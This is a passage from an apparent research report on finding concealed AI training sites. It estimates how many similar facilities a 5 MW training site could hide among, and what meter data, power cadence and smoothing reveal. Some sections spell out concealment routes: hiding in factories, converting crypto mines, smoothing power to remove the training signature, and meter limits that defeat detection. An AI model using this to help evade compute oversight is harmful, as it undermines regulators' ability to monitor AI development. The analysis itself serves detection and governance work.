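National totals therefore overstate the cover available in most places. In many of the 151 non-hyperscale cells, a single 5 MW training site could use as much electricity as all the mapped data centers in the cell combined, by the low estimate. An owner who wanted to hide a training site would have to build where data centers already cluster, or rely on factories and other large electricity users for cover.

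The permit data probably understate consumption. Janosov calculates 40 to 45 TWh a year for the hyperscale cells and calls it a conservative lower bound, while Guidi and colleagues' central estimate for hyperscale sites is 82 TWh. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, puts the number of purpose-built, single-building data centers at about 1,300 in 2024, which is close to the permit count. These lower counts seem to cover buildings designed as data centers, whereas the directories also list operators who occupy part of a building.

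### Server shipments as a check on the total

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) estimates energy use without counting buildings. It starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and estimates how many are still running. It then assigns each type of server an average power, adds storage and network equipment, and multiplies the sum by a factor for cooling and other overheads.

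An AI server's average power depends on how much of the time it is idle. A server that draws 8 kW while training and 2 kW while idle, and trains for 80% of the year, averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 kW. The laboratory uses averages because servers rarely, if ever, draw the power listed on their specification sheets, which is the sum of every component's maximum.

The report estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023. An update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts 2024 use at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity. It also slightly lowered the figures for earlier years, mainly because market-data suppliers had revised down their AI chip shipment figures. Shipment data can include chips in buildings that no directory lists, but they do not show where the chips went. The eight-site run in the sizing example would use about 0.05% of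 the 2024 total and the 80-site run about 0.5%, so neither would be visible in that total.

The laboratory's total is more useful for testing the directories. Guidi and colleagues (2024) assumed their 2,132 sites ran at 75% of capacity and got 192.6 TWh, almost exactly the laboratory's 2024 figure. That would leave no electricity for unlisted sites, which cannot be right. The later hyperscale study used 58% as its central case. At that rate, all 2,132 sites would use about 149 TWh, leaving 43 TWh for unlisted data centers.

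If enterprise data centers use a tenth of the national total, or 19 TWh, about 24 TWh remain. Data Center Map counts 858 more sites than the study does, and if those sites used the remaining 24 TWh, they would draw an average of about 3 MW each. That is a plausible size, which suggests that many of the sites missing from the study belong to the background population. But the calculation is sensitive to the rate of use. At 65% instead of 58%, only about 6 TWh would remain.

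### Enterprise server rooms

Enterprise data centers range from closets to whole buildings. Nobody has a reliable count of the sites, so the best evidence about them concerns servers and electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the laboratory found that colocation and hyperscale facilities held 74% of US servers in 2023, which leaves 26% for all other locations. Guidi and colleagues cite the laboratory's finding that internal data centers used more than 60% of server electricity in 2014 but about 10% in 2023.

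If both figures describe the same group of sites, a server in an enterprise data center uses about a third as much electricity as one elsewhere. This is consistent with AI equipment being concentrated in the largest facilities. It also means that an enterprise site drawing a steady 5 MW would be unusual for its type, though someone would have to know to check it.

Federal building statistics do little to locate these rooms. EIA estimates that servers used 7% of commercial-sector electricity in 2025, in projections that draw on its Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey, a periodic sample of US buildings. It places standalone data centers in a residual category called "other buildings". A server room inside an office or hospital shares that building's meter, so its consumption is normally counted in the building's total. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts count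 only data centers that occupy whole buildings, which excludes such rooms.

EIA's proposed survey would cover them in principle, because its definition includes a clearly separated part of a larger building. But EIA would first have to learn that the room exists, and US directories, like European ones, probably omit many enterprise sites.

Electricity use puts a rough upper limit on the number of larger enterprise sites. Ten percent of 192 TWh averages about 2,200 MW over a year. If all of it went to sites that drew 2.1 MW each, the average for the metered British data centers, there would be about 1,000 sites. The true number is probably well below that, because much of the electricity must go to closets and small rooms. If half of it does, there would be about 500 larger sites.

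### Low, middle and high estimates

The low estimate includes Ma's 1,300 purpose-built data centers and no enterprise rooms. It assumes that 68% of these data centers are between 1 and 20 MW, the same share as among the 2,132 listed sites. The middle estimate takes the 1,460 listed sites in that range and adds 500 enterprise sites, assuming that larger sites use half of all enterprise electricity and that none of the 500 is already in the directory. The high estimate applies the 68% share to all 2,990 sites in Data Center Map and adds 1,000 enterprise sites, assuming that small server rooms use no electricity.

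| Estimate | Commercial or purpose-built sites | Enterprise sites added | Total of 1–20 MW | Base rate with 8 training sites | Base rate with 80 training sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 890 | 0 | 890 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 12 |
| Middle | 1,460 | 500 | 1,960 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 26 |
| High | 2,040 | 1,000 | 3,040 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 39 |

The middle estimate could be too high or too low. EIA expects 1,400 respondents. If each is one site and the sizes follow the same curve, about 1,140 sites would be between 1 and 20 MW, which is lower than the middle estimate. However, the listed sites don't account for all the electricity used, which suggests a higher number. The enterprise figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it depends on a guess about how much electricity small rooms use.

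All three estimates are for 2024, and construction has continued since. The newer directory count for the EU is 27% higher than the older one. If the number of listed US sites has grown by the same percentage, the high estimate would rise to about 3,600. None of the estimates includes crypto mines or factories, which an investigator working only from electricity bills would also have to examine.

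## Counting crypto mines, factories and large commercial buildings

Most electricity customers that draw 1 to 20 MW are not data centers. Great Britain has roughly 1,800 customers of all kinds in that range, or about 27 per million people. At the same rate, the United States would have about 9,000. An investigator can rule out most of them by checking what they make or do. Cryptocurrency mines are much harder to distinguish from training sites, but there are far fewer of them.

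### Crypto mines in the United States

A crypto mine is a building or group of containers full of computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137 US mines, which the agency found through trade publications, company accounts, news reports, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. EIA established the maximum power of 101 of these mines, which together can draw 10,275 MW, an average of 102 MW each. Two mines on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, may each need up to 500 MW.

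Most of this capacity is therefore in mines too large for the background population. Individual mines on the list can hold 10,000 to 20,000 machines. One recent model draws 3.3 kW, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), so that many machines would need 33 to 66 MW before cooling. A 5 MW mine would need only about 1,500 machines. If mines vary in size as widely as the listed US data centers do, an average of 102 MW implies a median of about 34 MW, and about 50 of the 137 mines would be between 1 and 20 MW.

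The list probably omits many smaller mines, because EIA's sources mainly cover companies that publish accounts or make the news. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* adds that smaller mines are often exempt from local permits and frequently move to find cheaper power.

Electricity totals put a rough limit on how many mines are missing from the list. EIA estimated that US bitcoin mining used between 25 and 91 TWh in 2023, based on a global estimate by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and a US share of 38%. The 101 mines of known size would use about 70 TWh if they ran at 80% of capacity. If the US total was 91 TWh, that leaves 21 TWh, enough for about 480 other mines drawing 5 MW each. Cambridge's central estimate implies a US total of about 46 TWh, which is less than the known mines alone would use. A fair range for US mines of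 1 to 20 MW is therefore 50 to 500. The lower half is more likely, since the 36 listed mines of unknown size must use some of the remainder.

The mandatory emergency survey that EIA abandoned in 2024 could have narrowed this range. EIA had planned to collect data every month from February to July. Two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters in March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, EIA had not tried again by April 2026.

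New York's state agencies have published figures for 11 crypto-mining operators, which together use 7.7 TWh a year, or an average of 80 MW each. The operators generate 1.6 TWh of that on site, so an investigator who relied on grid meters would miss about a fifth of their consumption.

### The Texas register and conversion to AI

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1929* requires some crypto mines to register with the state. Its implementing rule covers mines that buy more than 75 MW and can interrupt at least 10% of their peak demand, according to the National Law Review's *Texas PUC Finalizes Registration Rule for Large Miners of Bitcoin* (2025). A 5 MW mine is far below that threshold, so the register omits the mines that most resemble a small training site.

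The register also doesn't reliably show what happens to a mine later. Some mining companies have moved into AI. Core Scientific, a large US miner, agreed in 2024 to convert some of its sites to host chips for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. The Public Utility Commission of Texas considered such cases and declined to add a formal process for removing a registration. An operator who puts a mine to another use may simply let the registration lapse.

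Converting a mine to AI training is expensive because most of its computers use chips designed only for mining Bitcoin. The new owner keeps the grid connection, the electrical equipment and perhaps the building, but has to buy AI chips, a fast network to connect them and often stronger cooling. The chip purchases would leave the same trail as for any other training site. The electricity supply would attract less attention, because the utility already expects a large computing load at that address. An investigator should not rule out a site just because the utility's files describe it as a crypto mine.

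### Large customers in British charging data

British electricity network charges can be used to estimate the number of large customers. Business sites pay a fixed daily charge set by their band. For larger sites, the band depends on agreed capacity, the most power the site may draw. Regulators measure this in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), and 1,000 kVA supplies at most 1 MW.

The energy regulator, Ofgem, set the band boundaries at the 40th, 70th and 85th percentiles of capacity, according to the consultancy Cornwall Insight. The four bands at each voltage level should therefore contain 40%, 30%, 15% and 15% of its sites. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations impact assessment* (2025) gives 8,708 sites in the lowest high-voltage band and 6,531 in the second, which matches the expected 4:3 ratio exactly. The top two bands should then have about 3,270 sites each. DCUSA's *The Application of the 2026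 TCR Banding Thresholds* (2025) gives the capacity limits that have applied since April 2026.

The daily charges also show how much electricity the sites use on average. NESO, the National Energy System Operator, divides the cost among the bands according to their consumption, and every site in a band pays the same amount, so the charge is proportional to the band's average consumption per site. Sites in the second high-voltage band together use 14 TWh a year, an average draw of 0.24 MW each, and pay £117 a day. Sites in the top band pay £529 a day, so they must draw about 1.1 MW each on average.

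The largest factories connect at extra-high voltage, and the charges also give a rough count of them. NESO expects to collect £6.27 billion in 2026/27. The business sites at low and high voltage account for about £3.08 billion, and some 29 million homes for about £2.36 billion. If the remaining £0.83 billion all came from extra-high-voltage sites, there would be about 1,300 of them. Plants connected directly to the transmission grid must pay part of that £0.83 billion, so a range of 1,000 to 1,300 is reasonable.

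| Connection | Agreed capacity | Sites | Average draw per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage | Up to 500 kVA | 8,708 | 0.07 MW |
| High voltage | 500–1,100 kVA | 6,531 | 0.24 MW |
| High voltage | 1,100–2,000 kVA | about 3,270 | 0.39 MW |
| High voltage | Above 2,000 kVA | about 3,270 | 1.1 MW |
| Extra-high voltage | Up to 3,500 kVA | 400–520 | 0.7 MW |
| Extra-high voltage | 3,500–11,000 kVA | 300–390 | 2.4 MW |
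| Extra-high voltage | 11,000–20,000 kVA | 150–200 | 5.3 MW |
| Extra-high voltage | Above 20,000 kVA | 150–200 | 12 MW |

Most sites in the top three extra-high-voltage bands probably draw between 1 and 20 MW, which gives 600 to 800 sites. In the top high-voltage band, a few big customers raise the average to 1.1 MW, so fewer than half of the sites are likely to exceed 1 MW. If their loads follow a lognormal distribution of plausible width, 25% to 42% of them do, or 800 to 1,400 sites. Altogether, about 1,400 to 2,200 British sites have an average draw of 1 to 20 MW, with a midpoint of 1,800. This total includes data centers, but probably not many more than the 150 or so estimated earlier.

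About 6,500 high-voltage sites alone have an agreed capacity above 1.1 MW, over three times the number of sites at any voltage that average 1 MW or more. A search based on connection agreements would therefore start with thousands of sites that come close to their limit for only a few hours a year, if ever.

### From Britain to the United States

Great Britain has about 67 million people, so 1,800 sites is 27 per million. At that rate, the European Union (450 million people) would have about 12,000 such sites and the United States (340 million) about 9,000.

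But the United States used 3,900 TWh of electricity in 2023, about 17 times as much as Great Britain, with only five times the population. If the number of large customers scales with total consumption, the United States has about 31,000. That is probably too high, because US homes also use much more electricity than British ones. With the uncertainty in the British count included, the two methods give a range of 7,000 to 38,000.

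Adding 890 to 3,040 data centers and up to 500 mines brings the US background population to between 8,000 and 42,000 facilities. The eight training sites in the sizing example would be one in 1,000 to one in 5,000 of these facilities, and 80 sites would be one in 100 to one in 500. In Great Britain, eight sites would be about one in 230. These odds assume that an investigator knows only a site's average power draw.

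### Which of them resemble a training site

Utilities know much more than that about their large customers. In Texas, any premises that exceeds 700 kW at least twice in a year must have detailed interval readings, according to Oncor's *IDR Versus Non-IDR Profiled Premises* (2016). A 5 MW training site would pass that threshold almost immediately. An official with access to the readings could compare the site's load with that of a foundry working in shifts or a hospital busiest by day.

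Large customers also react to prices in ways that would disrupt a training run. London Hydro's *Industrial Conservation Initiative* describes an Ontario scheme open to customers with an average monthly peak between 1 and 5 MW, and to some others. One of their main charges depends on their share of demand in the province's five highest hours, so they save money by cutting back when demand is high. During the system peak on June 24, 2025, they reduced demand by 1,600 MW, or about 6% of the total, according to IESO's *2025 Year in Review*. The owner of a training run could do the same, but all the chips in a synchronous run would have to stop, including those at other sites. A large customer that never cuts back is therefore somewhat more suspicious in Ontario than elsewhere, though many ordinary businesses can't interrupt their work either.

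Factories and hospitals also look different to an inspector. A foundry has furnaces, metal deliveries and a workforce, and a hospital has patients. Neither needs rows of computing cabinets that use megawatts, or a fiber connection suited to exchanging a model's parameters. Public records would be enough to rule out most of these sites without a visit.

They matter more as possible hosts for a cluster. If a factory with an average draw of 12 MW also housed a cluster the size of the Marin run, the extra 2 MW would add only 17% to its bill, and its owner could attribute the increase to a new production line. Checking the type of business would wrongly clear such a site. Interval readings could still help, because the cluster would raise the factory's demand at night and on holidays.

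Crypto mines have much more in common with training sites. They contain many computers, need a lot of cooling and use a lot of power around the clock. Unlike training sites, they can stop at any moment and lose only the income from that time, and EIA notes that they regularly cut consumption when electricity is expensive. Mines also transfer very little data, since each machine receives a short puzzle and returns an occasional answer. An inspector who could open a cabinet would be able to tell a mine from a training site at once, because mining machines cannot train a model. From outside, a mine is the most convincing ordinary explanation for a steady 5 MW load in a plain building, and there may be only a few hundred mines of that size in the country.

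### The search for illegal mines in Malaysia

Malaysia has searched for hidden computing sites on a large scale. Mining is legal there, but many miners steal their electricity. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), found 13,827 premises using stolen power for mining, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). TNB put its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

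The utility TNB has installed meters at some neighborhood substations, as The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* describes. Staff compare the electricity that passes through a substation with the amount billed to its customers, and a gap suggests theft. TNB also uses a database of suspect premises to plan inspections, according to the Daily Express' *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* (2025).

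Reports from the public may matter just as much. Coinlive's *Malaysia Loses Over RM4.57 Billion (US$1.1 Billion) To Illegal Crypto Mining Operations* reports an average of 2,303 complaints a year between 2020 and 2024. TNB found about 2,400 premises a year over nearly the same period. The numbers are close enough that complaints could have led to many of the discoveries, but nobody has published how many.

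Most of these mines were far smaller than a 5 MW training site. The average loss was about 330,000 ringgit per premises. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a Malaysian business pays, that is 660 MWh, or a steady 75 kW for a year. A 5 MW site uses 66 times as much. Officials have found mines in shops and homes, and Malay Mail (2026) reports that the deputy energy minister warned landlords that they may be held responsible for what their tenants do.

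Even the average loss may be an assumed figure. According to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026), TNB lost 10.46 million ringgit to 30 mines in the state of Melaka in 2024 and 29.63 million to 85 mines in 2025. Both totals come to almost exactly 348,600 ringgit per mine. Real thefts are unlikely to produce the same average two years in a row, so TNB probably multiplied the number of mines by a standard amount.

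The Malaysian campaign shows that a determined utility can find thousands of small computing sites in ordinary buildings. The campaign's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many mines TNB missed. Coinlive counted 610 cases in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024, but the rise could reflect more mining, better searching or both.

Its success also depended heavily on theft. If a training site pays for all its electricity, the substation's total matches the bills, and comparing them reveals nothing. The owner has no reason to tamper with a meter, and the utility has lost no money that would justify a raid. The remaining signs are the site's consumption and any noise or heat that neighbors notice. However, a miner can take 75 kW from a connection meant for a shop, while a 5 MW customer normally has to ask the utility for a dedicated connection. The utility would therefore know about a large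 training site from the start, but would need some reason to doubt the owner's explanation.

### Paying miners in China

China banned cryptocurrency trading and mining in 2021, so even miners who paid their bills were breaking the law. The ban drove much of the industry abroad, and the US share of global bitcoin mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% two years later. The Congressional Research Service cites Cambridge's estimate that China still had 21% in December 2021, months after the ban. The global bitcoin network drew an average of 12.3 GW in 2022. If it drew about the same at the end of 2021, miners in China were still using about 2.6 GW, more than six times the 400 MW needed for the 80-site training run.

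That estimate is uncertain because miners who break the law have good reason to disguise their location. China was absent from the top five countries in a 2024 survey, but respondents represented only about 48% of the network, and illegal miners were unlikely to answer. It is also unclear whether the authorities failed to find the remaining mines or knew about them and let them continue. Even so, the case gives reason not to assume that a government that controls its electricity companies can quickly eliminate computing it has banned.

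Electricity records can be useful even when miners aren't stealing power. EIA tracked five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where crypto miners had set up. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, and they used a growing share of it on site instead of sending it to the grid. EIA already knew about the mines from news articles and company reports, so the records only confirmed their presence. Investigators could look for the same pattern at other plants without a tip, but they couldn't tell from it what the new industrial load was for.

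## Measured loads: how AI training differs from offices, factories, mines and other servers

A 5 MW training site and a 5 MW foundry draw the same average power, but their patterns of use over time often distinguish them. The foundry's demand falls between shifts, while the training site draws nearly the same power at midnight as at noon. Within each second, the training site's power draw probably varies more than the foundry's, because its chips keep stopping to exchange results. Ordinary utility meters record the daily pattern but not these faster changes.

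### Days and weeks

Load factor is average draw divided by peak draw over the same period, so a site that averages 4 MW and peaks at 5 MW has a load factor of 80%. Training keeps chips at or near their rated power for days or months. According to the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), it therefore resembles a large, steady industrial load when viewed hour by hour. Power use for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity.

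*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives load factors of 98.7% for training, 92.3% for inference and 95.4% for a mixture. These figures come from a load-profile generator rather than meters, and each covers a single day, so they leave out quiet weekends. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole years from power measurements on real chips. The simulated 10 MW data center ran thousands of separate jobs a day, both training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). Its load factor was 39% when jobs occupied a fifth of the computers on average, and 81% when they occupied four-fifths.

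| Load | Load factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one day | 99% | Simulation |
| Inference, one day | 92% | Simulation |
| 10 MW data center with many training jobs, one year | 39–81% | Simulation from chip measurements |
| 1 MW inference site, one year | 49–83% | Simulation from chip measurements |
| Office at full load for 12 hours each weekday, 30% otherwise | 55% | Arithmetic |
| Factory with one eight-hour weekday shift, 20% otherwise | 39% | Arithmetic |
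| The same factory with two shifts | 58% | Arithmetic |
| Crypto mine that stops for 200 hours a year | 98% | Arithmetic |

The office, factory and mine figures are only illustrations, but British charging data support the pattern they show. Average draw is 20% to 35% of agreed capacity at sites with 1,100 to 2,000 kVA, and 27% to 48% at sites with 11,000 to 20,000 kVA. True load factors are somewhat higher because many sites never reach their agreed capacity, but most large businesses' loads are still far from flat. Exceptions include glassworks, chemical plants and other factories that cannot easily stop.

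The year-long simulations show that the flatness of a site's load depends more on how busy its computers are than on what they do. With four-fifths of the computers occupied, the inference site had a load factor of 83% and the training site 81%. A single long training run would be flatter than either because it has no gaps between jobs. But a site that trains for 100 days and then shuts down has a load factor of at most 27% for the year, so an investigator would have to calculate it over weeks instead.

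*Data Centre Impact Study* (Lonsdale-Smith and Moses-Gair, 2025) analyzed half-hourly meter readings from 32 data centers on National Grid's distribution network in the Midlands, South West England and South Wales. Data centers there average 2.4 MW of capacity and contain little AI equipment, so they are good examples of the ordinary sites that AI training might hide among. The study averaged the sites' peak readings for each half-hour. At the 19 enterprise data centers, this average rose by up to 7% of agreed capacity during weekday working hours. At the 13 colocation sites it rose by only 2%, probably because tenants' websites and stored files need power around the clock.

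Averaging across sites hides some variation, but a colocation hall's load evidently can be almost as flat as a training site's. The level of the load may distinguish the two better than its shape. Lonsdale-Smith and Moses-Gair suggest that colocation operators tend to overestimate their needs when they agree on a capacity, because they don't know what their tenants will use. A colocation hall's load would then be flat but well below the agreed capacity, whereas the owner of a training run knows how many chips are coming and can use nearly the whole connection.

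### Minutes

Training also has interruptions that last for seconds or minutes. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model, power took about three minutes to climb while the software loaded the model and data. In another job, which trained an image generator, the program regularly paused to test the model, and the power of its 16 servers then ranged from about 12 to 48 kW.

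Load also swings when the computers save a checkpoint, the copy from which a run resumes after a fault. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes a sharp drop in load during the save, followed by a rapid return to high use. Faults are common in large runs. Llama 3 training on 16,384 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. At the same rate per chip, the 29,000-chip run in the sizing example would have about 14 a day.

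The size of the dip on a utility meter depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a 5 MW site falls to 1.5 MW when its chips stop. A one-minute checkpoint would lower a 15-minute average reading to about 4.8 MW, which is easy to overlook. A ten-minute restart within one interval would lower it to about 2.7 MW.

In a synchronous run across eight sites, a fault at any one stops all eight. Their meters would then show dips in the same intervals, several times a day if restarts take minutes. Unrelated businesses might dip together during a grid fault or a price peak, but they have no reason to do so repeatedly at random hours. An investigator with interval data for many customers could look for such coincidences without knowing which sites to suspect. Nobody appears to have tested this, and better recovery software would shorten the dips.

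Low-communication training would weaken the coincidences, because one site can keep running when another fails. But it might add a slow rhythm to each site's power draw. In the Covenant-72B run, participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for about 70 seconds. If a site's draw fell by half during each exchange, a 15-minute reading that contained a whole exchange would be about 4% lower than one that contained none, or 0.2 MW lower at a 5 MW site. A developer who kept the chips computing during the exchange to save time would remove most of this difference.

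### Seconds

The fastest pattern comes from synchronous training, in which chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. While a chip computes, its arithmetic units are busy and it draws close to its rated maximum power. During the exchange those units are mostly idle, so power drops until the next batch begins. Engineers try to overlap the two phases, but some idle time usually remains.

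In synchronous training, the chips' power draw rises and falls together, so their swings add up at the building's meter. A 5 MW site in the sizing example has about 3,600 H100s, so its total swing is about 3,600 times that of one chip. If the chips varied independently, their combined fluctuation would grow only with the square root of their number, to about 60 times that of one chip, which would not matter at the meter.

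*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models AI training as a load that cycles 0.5 to 1.5 times per second. The computing phase fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and demand falls by an average of 30% while the chips exchange results. Later work often relies on these values. At a site with 5 MW of chips, power would alternate between 5 and 3.5 MW about once a second, and average draw would be between 4.3 and 4.7 MW, depending on how long the exchange takes.

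These numbers are assumptions that Ko and Zhu assembled from several sources, and no single facility supplied all three. The frequency comes from grid monitoring reports that linked AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second, and the phase lengths come from studies of individual computers.

The true swing at a 5 MW site could be smaller or larger. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, half of the 1.4 kilowatts per chip in the sizing example, which includes servers and cooling. The chips at a 5 MW site therefore account for about 2.5 MW, and a 30% drop in their power is 0.75 MW. But *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, reports that an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when communication begins. If every chip did that at once, the swing would be 2 MW.

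*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time between drops also varies with the size of the job, from about a second to tens of seconds. Among the dispersed designs described earlier, Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan takes about five seconds to process a batch, and Covenant-72B took 40 seconds per training step. A dispersed run may therefore cycle more slowly than the usual figure of once per second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that faster ripples, of 5 to 30 cycles per second, can appear within the computing phase.

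### Field measurements

Choukse and colleagues, of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, published a power trace from a large production job on racks of H100s. Most of the energy in its swings lies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, which broadly supports Ko and Zhu's range. They do not state the sampling rate, but it must have been at least six readings a second, because capturing a swing takes at least two readings per cycle.

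In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger site, with 150 MW of power and 83,000 GB200 chips. They report that a single training job on most of the chips creates large, synchronized power swings across the whole data center. Their routine records are too coarse to show the rhythm of these swings well. Each rack's power supply takes a reading every tenth of a second but averages the readings over a full second, and the monitoring system saves a value only every few seconds. To check the sensors, the engineers had to connect an oscilloscope to a rack. An inspector who asked for the operator's logs might therefore learn little about the rhythm.

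Vercellino and colleagues made their traces public. They recorded ten readings a second on up to 64 H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. The readings came from sensors inside the chips and processors, so they exclude cooling and any effect the building's electrical equipment might have on the signal.

| Where | Scale | Readings | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
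| Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA | Large production job on H100s | Rate not stated, at least six a second | Swings of 0.2–3 cycles per second |
| Meta | 150 MW, 83,000 GB200 chips | One-second averages, saved every few seconds | Large swings across the site |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Up to 64 H100s | Ten a second | Slow start, rapid fluctuation, pauses |
| National Grid | 32 ordinary British data centers | One every 30 minutes | Flat, or higher in working hours |

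None of these is a fast meter record from the power connection of a 1 to 20 MW training site, which is the measurement an investigator would most want. The Meta site is too large, the laboratory's jobs drew less than 0.1 MW, and the British meters are too slow.

Grid organizations have seen the effects of training on the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids. A NERC white paper calls training swings of hundreds of megawatts a "high likelihood, high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025) lists incidents that include an oscillation caused by a computing load in Texas and another from a data center on the network of Dominion, northern Virginia's main utility. Such reports confirm that training can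 disturb a grid, but they concern facilities far larger than 5 MW. In 2019, a malfunctioning Florida power plant set off a widespread oscillation with a swing of about 200 MW, according to Choukse and colleagues. A swing of 1.5 MW is less than 1% of that, and instruments that monitor a whole region would be unlikely to detect it.

### What interval meters record

An interval meter adds up energy use and saves one total per period. In 15 minutes, a training site with a one-second cadence completes about 900 cycles, and the highs and lows average out. Only an unfinished cycle at the edge of the interval can affect the total. With a 1.5 MW swing, it changes the reading by at most about 0.4 kW, or less than a hundredth of a percent of the site's draw. The cadence therefore can't be recovered from the saved readings.

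Shorter metering intervals help only if they are very short. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that averaging over one second weakens the signal about a hundredfold. The detector they tested in simulation needed at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as a 15-minute meter saves.

Interval data still show slower patterns, such as when a site began to draw power, how fast its load grew, whether the load falls at night, on weekends or when prices rise, and how close it stays to the agreed capacity. Several new customers that reached a steady load in the same week, then stopped in the same week three months later, would be worth a closer look. Interval data also cover past months, whereas a fast meter records only from the day it is installed.

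A utility might install a fast recorder for ordinary reasons. Choukse and colleagues list flickering lights among the effects of rapid power swings. On a weak local line, a swing of a megawatt or more might bother neighbors, and engineers investigating a complaint would need one. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) has sections on oscillations and power quality, so utilities will probably measure such effects more often, at least at large sites.

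### Batteries and power smoothing

The same concern for the grid leads operators to remove the signal. Utilities may limit how fast a customer's demand can change and how strongly it can oscillate. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to comply. Software can give the chips pointless calculations whenever their power drops. The chips can hold themselves above a minimum power. Batteries and capacitors in the racks can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute.

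The software that Choukse and colleagues built slowed training by less than 5%. Meta's version slowed training by less than 3% and, according to Ardestani and colleagues, completely removed the training pulses across the site. At its highest setting, the minimum-power feature in NVIDIA's GB200 still lets power vary over a range equal to at least 20% of the chip's rated power. In a simulation on the H100 trace, that setting increased energy use by 10.5%. Storage avoids most of this wasted energy. With the *EasyRider* supply, an 80% drop in a rack's power reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds.

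Such equipment is becoming standard. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that combine power limits, energy storage and deliberate power burning. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* argues that the features built into some newer racks are not a lasting solution because they wear out in one to two years. Oracle uses software instead. Pressure to smooth power use is also growing. Developments Today's *NERC escalates concern over a new kind of grid instability* reports that NERC has issued its highest level of alert, which requires grid companies to act, on computing loads, including AI training and crypto mines.

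Smoothing is therefore poor evidence that an owner intends to hide, and a load without a cadence does little to rule out training at the site. A 5 MW site strains the grid much less than a 150 MW one, so its utility may never ask for smoothing, but the owner could still get it with the racks.

Smoothing the load still leaves signs of training. Running pointless calculations raises average draw, so the load on an interval meter looks even flatter and closer to full capacity. Battery storage leaves the cadence intact between the batteries and the chips, where Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter. If the batteries are inside the racks, that meter would have to be there too.

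### Ordinary loads with a similar pattern

Inference uses the equipment most similar to that used for training, and a busy inference site's power draw is nearly as flat, but the two usually differ over periods of seconds. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create the repeated fluctuations that training does. Requests arrive at irregular times, and separate groups of chips handle them independently, so their ups and downs partly cancel.

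There are exceptions. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a company running a large batch of stored requests, for instance to evaluate a model, may repeat the same synchronized steps for hours. Servers that only process incoming prompts may do the same under constant demand. Scientific programs can also alternate between calculation and communication. The power controller on one NVIDIA A100 chip produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. This rhythm should matter less at a large site because the controllers on different chips are not synchronized.

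Fine-tuning is a harder case because it is training on a smaller scale. Ko and Zhu model it with 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second and a drop of 80%. A colocation tenant that adapts models for its customers could produce a cadence every day while using far less computing than a regulated amount. The cadence shows that chips are working in step, but not how large the model is or whether other sites are taking part.

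Some factory machines, such as presses and welders, also draw power in regular pulses, but many of these machines stop at night, and their owners can point to a product. Crypto mines are harder than factories to tell from training on an interval meter, but easier on a fast one. Mining machines work independently, so their power draw should have no shared rhythm, and 5 MW of them should look steady from one second to the next. A training site with good smoothing would look just as steady. Only the mine's shutdowns at price peaks would then distinguish their electricity use.

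## Detection experiments: from chip sensors to the building's meter

Two experiments published in 2026 used sensors on or beside a chip to identify AI training with 97% to 98% accuracy. Investigators can use such sensors only after finding the building and gaining access to it. To search from outside, they would need to identify training at the building's power connection, which researchers have so far tested only in simulation.

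### Counters inside the chip

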